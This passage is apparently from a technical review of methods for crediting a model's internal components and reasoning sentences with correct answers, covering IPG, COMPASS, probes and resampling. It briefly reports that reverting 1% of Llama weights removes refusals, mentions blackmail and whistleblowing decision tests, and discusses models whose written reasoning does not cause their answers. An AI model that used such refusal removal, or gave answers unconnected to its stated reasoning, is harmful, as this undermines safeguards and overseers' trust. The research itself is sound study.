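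Greedy decoding removes the random draws but does not solve the problem. Multiplying any activation by 1.1 can change an early token and so alter the rest of the solution, which makes each intervention rather like a new random seed. This would explain why random neurons appear to help. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) adds that some models' outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, and it questions comparisons based on accuracy from a single pass over 30 AIME questions. To show that IPG's neurons are special, a researcher could amplify a few hundred random sets of neurons and count how many reach 20.0%.

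The IPG scores also come from sampled solutions, while the main evaluation used greedy decoding. A component can make successful samples more frequent without changing the one solution that greedy decoding produces. Li and colleagues ran a separate test with sampling. The Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per question, and they measured pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight solutions is right.

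| Test | Pass@8, unmodified | Pass@8, IPG components amplified |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 94.8% |
| MATH-500 | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 25.1% | 32.6% |

All three scores rose, which is somewhat reassuring. But pass@8 measures whether at least one of eight solutions is correct, while IPG attributes the average success of a single solution to the model's internal components. The share of the 16 solutions that were correct would test the theory more directly.

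### The rivals explained a different quantity

Li and colleagues compared IPG with three established attribution methods: integrated gradients, Neuron Shapley and AttnLRP. Neuron Shapley averages the effect of removing a neuron over many combinations of the other neurons. AttnLRP changes the rules of the backward pass so that credit passes more evenly through attention and other nonlinear operations. They applied all three to a fixed-token score of the answer, while IPG used several complete solutions to each question, weighted by quality.

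The comparison therefore changed both the method and its target. A fixed-token score of the answer gives little credit for intermediate results already written out. Integrated gradients may have scored 0.091 on overlap because it explained the last step of the solution, while the reference set measured effects on the whole solution.

Because IPG itself uses integrated gradients, a fairer test would apply them to the log-probability of whole solutions, weighted by their advantages. If IPG reuses one group of solutions at every point on its path, as its pseudocode suggests, this test would be equivalent to IPG, and the gap between 0.305 and 0.091 would come entirely from the choice of score. A second test could give every solution a weight of 1. If the overlap stayed near 0.3, the outcome would have very little effect, and IPG would mostly be finding components that matter for writing mathematics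 of any quality.

Stronger rival methods now exist as well. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a score for each component by gradient descent. At each training step, they pick a random number k, leave roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, and replace the other components' activations with those from a different prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour with fewer components. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best entry. It also beat integrated gradients and AttnLRP in their own tests on that benchmark. The benchmark uses logit differences between single tokens, so it doesn't directly test attribution for long solutions. But Arora and colleagues also trained their method by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores for whole responses, which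 would make it a natural rival for IPG. They found that returning 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove its refusals.

A comparison with ReFT, which trains small changes to a model's hidden states, is less useful because ReFT lowered both models' accuracy, so any method that left them roughly unchanged would beat it. After Li and colleagues trained it on 1,000 GSM8K solutions, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 62.5% for the Qwen model and from 85.9% to 77.9% for the Llama model. They suggest that ReFT overfitted and learned to imitate text instead of reaching right answers.

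### The verdict against the reward model

Only one experiment compares the verifier's verdict with the reward model as signals for accuracy. Li and colleagues computed IPG scores for the Qwen model with each signal and amplified the top-scoring components at layer 24.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy, verdict as signal | Accuracy, reward model as signal | Extra right answers with the reward model |
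|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 64.2% | 65.8% | 8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 26.8% | 35.4% | 17 |

With the verdict, the gains over the unmodified model were 23 questions on GSM8K, 6 on MATH-500 and 3 on AIME. The GSM8K gain is nearly as large as with the reward model. The MATH-500 gain could easily be due to chance.

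The two signals differ by a large amount only on GPQA. An accuracy of 26.8% is 53 right answers, close to the average of 49.5 expected from guessing among four options, with a standard deviation of about 6. The reward model's 70 right answers are well above guessing. Random neurons also scored 26.8% in the main experiment, but the settings may not match, since the comparison of signals used only layer 24, while the main experiments drew on layers 20 to 26 and the random score is an average over several seeds. Comparing the two signals with each other is safer, but their gap of 17 questions is not decisive either. It is significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 75 questions switched between right and wrong across the two conditions.

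The reward-model results also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, the reward model gave 33.3% on GPQA and 16.7% on AIME, which put the verdict one problem ahead on AIME. The four figures for the verdict did not change.

The verdict can reasonably be expected to do worse on GPQA. If a model guesses, a right answer is almost no evidence that the reasoning before it was sound. With groups of three or five solutions, IPG would then give credit to whatever happened to accompany a lucky guess. A reward model scores the whole solution, so it can rank sound reasoning higher and provide a usable signal even when all the verdicts in a group agree, including when every answer is wrong.

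This leaves two explanations for the reward model's advantage. It may supply better information about each solution, or it may only supply information about more questions. A researcher could test which is right by using enough questions to give both signals the same number of informative groups. If the verdict then performed as well, more sampling would remove the need for a reward model.

The layer-24 test is the most relevant evidence for attributing a verifier's verdict, and it supports a modest effect on easy maths problems. The larger effects of removing features, and the other accuracy results, depend on a reward model that may also give higher scores for clear layout or a confident tone. Components that promote those qualities would then score well under IPG whether or not they helped the model reach the right answer.

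### Does integrating along the path help?

Li and colleagues also ranked components by the plain policy gradient at the actual activations, without integrating from the reference. They tested neurons and features on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, with all other settings unchanged. Ranking by the plain gradient improved accuracy only modestly, and they credit integration with making the attributions less noisy and more faithful.

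This test changes only one thing, so it is cleaner than the comparison with other methods. It is still a weak test because amplification responds little to the quality of a ranking and AIME adds noise. The test also did not include removal, which is where integration should, in theory, improve predictions most.

Another study of reasoning, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), found almost no benefit from integrated gradients over a plain gradient. It used gradients to measure how much one reasoning step influences another, then looked for a small set of steps that was enough to support the answer. In one setting, that set made up 27.8% of the reasoning with a plain gradient and 26.1% with integrated gradients (smaller is better), and results varied by about 14 points between examples. The study kept the plain gradient because integration took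 much more computation. It measured influence between steps of text and used only five points on the path, so it doesn't refute the result for IPG, but it gives no reason to expect a large effect.

### Transfer to other questions and to a distilled model

Li and colleagues chose components on one maths dataset and amplified them on the other. If IPG had only found neurons that suit particular test questions, the gains should disappear on the second dataset.

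| Components amplified in the Qwen model | Chosen on MATH-500, tested on GSM8K | Chosen on GSM8K, tested on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Most active neurons | 82.9% | 63.6% |
| IPG neurons | 83.8% | 65.0% |
| IPG features | 84.1% | 64.4% |

IPG's neurons added 18 right answers on GSM8K and 10 on MATH-500, while the most active neurons added 7 and 3. IPG's gain was about two thirds of what it achieved when components were chosen on the same dataset, which counts against simple overfitting. Both datasets consist of maths problems with short answers, so a component that improves answer formatting would transfer just as well as one that improves reasoning.

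Li and colleagues also took neurons identified in the Qwen model and amplified the same neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. Both models started from the same base model, so neurons with the same number plausibly have similar roles. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.0% on GSM8K, from 61.4% to 62.0% on MATH-500, and from 16.7% to 30.0% on AIME. They conclude that distillation may strengthen reasoning components the base model already has.

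The unmodified distilled model averages 28.7% on AIME and 84.9% on MATH-500 in the evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who generally allowed up to 32,768 tokens per solution. The amplified model's 30.0% on AIME is close to the unmodified model's score, and its 62.0% on MATH-500 is far below it. A token limit might explain both results. Li and colleagues list generation limits of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and a solution that stops before the boxed answer counts as wrong. If amplification made the solutions shorter, more of them would reach the boxed answer within the limit.

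### Length, reflection and safety

Other experiments used signals unrelated to correctness. In the distilled model, Li and colleagues used the number of tokens as the signal and scaled the top 1% of neurons. Raising the scaling factor from 0.5 to 2.0 over seven settings shortened the average GSM8K solution from 2,777 tokens to 1,795, with one small reversal, and accuracy rose from 73.2% to 78.9%. This steady response is more convincing than a gain at a single setting. Like a correctness verdict, a token count is not differentiable with respect to an activation. But token counts differ for almost every solution, so they rarely leave a group without a signal.

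When the signal was the count of reflection phrases such as "wait", amplification raised the average count in the same model's AIME solutions from 113.9 to 156.5. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 20.0%, a gain of one problem.

A safety test used a neural classifier that labels responses harmful or harmless, a yes-or-no signal like a verifier's verdict. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, amplifying the neurons chosen by Integrated Policy Gradient raised the share of harmless responses from 89.5% to 90.3%, and suppressing them lowered it to 85.8%. Amplifying neurons chosen by activation size gave 89.6%, and suppressing them gave 89.1%. As with mathematics, the methods differed more under suppression than under amplification.

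Li and colleagues also tried to work out what individual components do. They amplified single neurons and features, collected the answers that became correct, and had GPT-5 mini assign each improvement to one of four abilities, such as calculation or understanding the question. Feature 8053 mainly improved calculation, while neuron 940 affected both thoroughness and understanding. The resulting ability profiles leave out any answers that became wrong. Repeating the procedure with random neurons would show how much of each profile comes from the labelling.

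A right answer is also weak evidence of better reasoning. In one published example, the distilled model counts the letter "r" in "strawberry" and answers 2. With one neuron amplified by a factor of 1.1, it correctly answers 3. But in its new working, the model first lists six r's, then identifies the contradiction and counts again.

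## Intervening and checking the answer again

Another approach is to disable a component, have the model generate new solutions, and run the verifier on them. This needs no derivative and, unlike patching with a logit difference, captures effects that pass through changed tokens. Li and colleagues used direct ablation as the reference for IPG's rankings, but a reliable comparison requires a large number of answers.

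### The price of a two-point difference

If the model succeeds with probability p and writes n independent answers in each condition, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the smaller model in the IPG experiments, solves 63% of MATH-500. For a difference of 2 percentage points to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 1 point, so

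n = 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 / 0.01² ≈ 4,700.

Each layer's hidden state in this model has 1,536 neurons. Testing them one at a time requires generating about seven million answers for a single layer, plus one set from the intact model that all the tests share.

Even that many answers are too few for a reliable search. If a neuron's true effect is exactly 2 points, the estimate will fall short of two standard errors half the time, and detecting the effect 80% of the time takes about 9,100 answers per condition. If none of the 1,536 neurons had any effect, about 70 would still pass the test by chance. Requiring four standard errors would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would quadruple the number of answers needed.

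Using the same questions in both conditions removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between questions. With one greedy answer per question, only questions whose verdict changes add noise. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then roughly √(c/n), where c is the share of verdicts that change in either direction and n is the number of questions. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,000 questions if disabling a neuron changes 10% of the verdicts, and about 3,000 if it changes 30%, but MATH-500 has only 500.

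Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran a test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. They selected heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, then disabled either these or random heads from the same layers. The model answered each of 32 maths problems 16 times per condition. With every head working, accuracy was 64.1%. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Accuracy fell to 27.7% with 512 selected heads disabled and to 37.3% with 512 random heads disabled.

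The 9.6-point difference between those last two figures is significant (p = 0.02), even though their confidence intervals overlap widely. Both conditions used the same problems, so they can be compared problem by problem, which gives the difference a standard error of 3.8 points. It would have been about 7 points if the problems had been different.

Disabling neurons in groups requires fewer answers because the effects are larger. A 20-point drop in accuracy equals two standard errors with only about 50 answers per condition. A researcher could divide the 1,536 neurons into 24 groups of 64, test each group with 4,700 answers, and then examine neurons only in the groups that affect accuracy. The first round would take about 112,000 answers. A researcher could also disable a different random 5% of the neurons for each answer and fit a regression to the verdicts. If accuracy stays near 63%,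 about 49,000 answers would estimate every neuron's effect with a standard error of 1 point.

However, both designs measure something other than the effect of removing one component alone. The regression measures a neuron's average effect when about 77 others are also missing, and a group test can miss two neurons whose effects cancel out. A group's effect is also little guide to the effects of its members. If the loss from the 512 random heads were spread evenly, each would account for 0.05 points, and detecting the effect of one head alone would take almost seven million answers per condition.

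### COMPASS: steering eight attention heads

A calculation that takes little compute can narrow the search before any intervention. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a four-step method that uses verdicts to find attention heads that raise accuracy when pushed in the right direction.

1. The model answers each training question once, from a prompt that asks for the answer without any working. A grading program labels the answers right or wrong. For GSM8K and MATH, the researchers kept 800 of each.
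2. For every head, the program averages the head's output at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It does this separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the head's correctness direction θ. The spread of the head's outputs along θ is σ.
3. The program compares the first tokens of right and wrong answers. Right answers tend to start with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. A head gets a high score if moving its output along θ directly raises the logits of tokens that start right answers and lowers those of tokens that start wrong ones.
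4. The program selects the eight highest-scoring heads in a band of late layers and adds ασθ to their outputs while the model answers new questions. The researchers chose the band and the strength α by measuring accuracy on 300 separate questions.

Written out, the score in the third step is

score = Σ Δp(v) × (change in the logit of v per unit of α),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and Δp(v) is how much more often v starts a right answer than a wrong one. The verdict only sorts the examples, so nobody has to differentiate it. The first token's logits act as the surrogate. The calculation takes no extra runs of the model, but it ignores later layers and the final rescaling step, so it cannot reliably compare heads at different depths. That is why the method looks only at late layers.

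In the table, ITI (inference-time intervention) is an older method that steers the eight heads whose activations best predict correctness. Fractional Reasoning steers every layer along the difference between a prompt that asks for step-by-step work and one that does not.

| Model and test | Direct-answer prompt | ITI | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 83.7% |
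| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 65.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |

On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step work gave an accuracy of 83.4% for Llama, 92.3% for Qwen3 and 96.1% for Gemma. COMPASS roughly matched that prompt on Llama and did worse on the other two, though its answers were shorter. The heads and strength chosen on GSM8K also helped on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, where Llama's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1%.

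Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and all eight that COMPASS steered in the development tests were in the last layer. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy was 65.0% without steering, 75.1% with one head steered, 80.4% with two, 81.9% with four and 83.7% with eight. Steering one head gave more than half the gain from steering eight. But the researchers had set the number at eight in advance, and accuracy was still rising at that point.

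The controls support both the choice of heads and the choice of direction, but the evidence for the direction is stronger. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% with the selected heads steered, 41.1% with random heads from the same band, 39.7% with a random direction, and 40.8% without steering. The difference between selected and random heads is about 20 questions. Reversing the direction had a much larger effect, lowering Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 46.8%, well below the unsteered level.

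These heads probably control whether the model shows its working. The prompt told the model not to, but the steered Llama wrote 143 tokens per GSM8K answer instead of 93. In one printed example, the unsteered model answers "15 kg" to a question about milk from 30 sheep. The steered model starts with "To find the total milk collected", works out the two halves and gets 45. A useful further control would be to put "To" at the start of every answer and leave the activations unchanged.

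The interventions also push the heads far outside their normal range. The chosen strength in the development tests was 15.66 standard deviations for Llama and 25.53 for Qwen3. Pushing a head this hard shows what it can make the model do, but it would take an ablation to show that the model's usual right answers depend on that head.

### Encoding correctness and causing it

A component encodes correctness if its activation helps predict the verdict, and it causes correctness if changing the activation changes how often the model is right. Suppose that, in the two-method example, a second activation copies h but no later layer uses the copy. The copy predicts the verdict exactly as well as h does, but setting it to zero doesn't change the model's answers.

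Question difficulty produces the same pattern in real models. An activation that is high for easy questions will predict right answers even if it contributes nothing to them. ITI selects heads only by how well their activations predict right answers. On MATH-500, it lowered the accuracy of all three models, with Llama's falling from 42.4% to 23.6%.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap in models that were already writing out their reasoning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a hidden state whether a solution was wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time. But removing the probe's error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and at the highest strength it lowered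 the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

When Yuan and colleagues replaced hidden states in a new solution with those from a correct one, accuracy fell from 65% to 35%. An equal mixture of the two reduced it to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The patching result is weak evidence for this, because the transplanted states came from different text and seem to have wrecked the model's output, which would lower accuracy whether or not the original signal had a role.

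Their selection test is more informative. The 3B model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and for 88% of the problems at least one was right. Picking the solution with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. A probe that mainly detects hard problems would also do only slightly better than a random pick, since difficulty is the same for all 12 solutions. But the error scores differed somewhat between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

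COMPASS also uses a direction that separates right from wrong attempts, yet it raised accuracy a great deal, probably because its models could easily improve by starting to work the problem out. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested were already doing this.

### Resampling a sentence and everything after it

Researchers can also intervene on the written reasoning. They can cut a solution just before a sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. This assigns credit to text instead of components, but it shows where in a solution the outcome changes.

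Bogdan and colleagues chose 10 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 25–75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. They sampled 100 continuations from each sentence until the answer had settled. The model often rewrites a removed sentence in other words, so they compared the original only with replacements that had a clearly different meaning. They measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and the distribution with those replacements.

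Sentences in which the model makes a plan or expresses doubt mattered more than sentences in which it carries out calculations. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits, but the right answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and the success rate jumps.

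An older method cuts off the reasoning at each point and makes the model answer immediately. It missed sentence 13 because the model could not yet give the right answer at that point. It favoured the later calculations, which the model would usually have written anyway once it had the plan.

The number of tokens the model must generate depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. According to *Cliff Tokens* (2026), testing every token requires generating about NT²/2 tokens, where T is the length of the solution in tokens and N is the number of continuations from each point. With 100 continuations and the average length in *Thought Anchors*, 4,208 tokens, that is 885 million tokens for one solution. Testing 144 sentences instead takes about 30 million. Larger studies use fewer continuations. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) covers 144,000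 solutions at each model size but mostly uses 8 continuations per point. For a success rate near one half, 8 continuations give a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 continuations.

A removed idea can also come back later in the solution, so *Thought Branches* resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out. In tests of decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing, it also found that handwritten insertions had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model could have produced at that point. The model often ignored or quickly overrode the handwritten text.

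A jump in the success rate may still exaggerate the value of a step. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a marked point with starting again from the question, using the same total number of tokens. When starting again from the question, the model could almost always reach the same state within that total.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* measures importance another way, by deleting sentences without replacing them. With its gradient-guided search, 18–31% of the steps were enough to reach the answer, depending on the model and test. Removing steps in random order left 22–33%, so most steps were unnecessary and the gradient guidance added little.

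### The long-run value of the next token

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tested single tokens and examined whether the model's activations carry information about the tokens' consequences. They took 500 maths problems of medium difficulty for Qwen3-1.7B and chose a point in a solution to each where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. At each point, they tried every token with a probability of at least 1%, sampled 128 continuations after each token and checked the answers. In total, they tested 2,715 tokens with 347,520 continuations.

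The best and worst tokens at each point differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points in measured success. Chance could account for much of this gap. Even if five tokens all led to a right answer exactly half the time, sampling 128 continuations of each would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

Prediction is better evidence, because activations cannot predict sampling noise on new problems. A linear probe using four numbers from one feed-forward block ranked pairs of tokens with an accuracy (AUC) of 58.7%, where 50% is chance. Ranking by the token's own probability gave 50.9%. The probe's advantage is modest and somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues report the best of many combinations of layer, activation type and number of dimensions.

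A probe then chose the token at up to 64 uncertain points in each solution, on 100 problems that had not been used to fit it. The success rate rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). Choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the probe's information accounts for perhaps 2.7 points of the gain.

The intervention changed tokens, not activations. It shows that the activations encode something useful about the future, but the four numbers might have no influence on what the model writes. To test whether they do, a researcher would have to alter the numbers and let the model choose its own tokens.

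### When the answer does not come through the reasoning

Resampling sentences assumes that the written reasoning affects the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test this assumption in models trained with verifiers.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the reasoning after each token k and makes the model answer. If p_k is the probability of the answer at that point and p_T its probability after all T tokens, then

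CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, here between giving that answer and not giving it. If the probability is 0.9 from beginning to end, CIR is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 in bits.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to infer it from the remaining text, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

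Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. Over training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model could give nearly the same answer with little or no reasoning. In an extreme case, by the end of training on a number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B wrote only "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's template.

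They also trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than those trained to reason. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

Training can raise low scores. On eight tasks with scores near zero, training the model to imitate 64 worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised accuracy and increased final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, ordinary GRPO alone raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The problem therefore seems worst on tasks that a model can learn to answer directly.

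A low CIR shows that the model doesn't need the reasoning, but the reasoning may still affect its output. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied two versions of a model that solved 98% and 99% of the problems without any supplied reasoning. Giving them reasoning written by other versions still clearly affected their output. CIR would be close to zero for a model that can already produce the answer without the reasoning, even if a mistake in the reasoning could change that answer.

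A correct answer therefore need not have come through the written reasoning. A component may carry information from the question directly to the answer while the model writes unrelated text in between. Resampling the sentences would then identify none as important, and it would be a mistake to credit the components that produced them with the answer.

Disabling a component can affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning that leads to it. To separate these two routes, a researcher can disable the component under two conditions. In the first, the model writes its own reasoning and then the answer. In the second, it receives the intact model's reasoning and writes only the answer. Suppose accuracy falls from 63% to 55% in the first condition and to 62% in the second. Then about seven of the eight points lost depend on changes to the reasoning text. If accuracy falls to 55% in both,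 the component acts mainly on the answer itself. The second condition takes little compute because the model generates only a few tokens per question.
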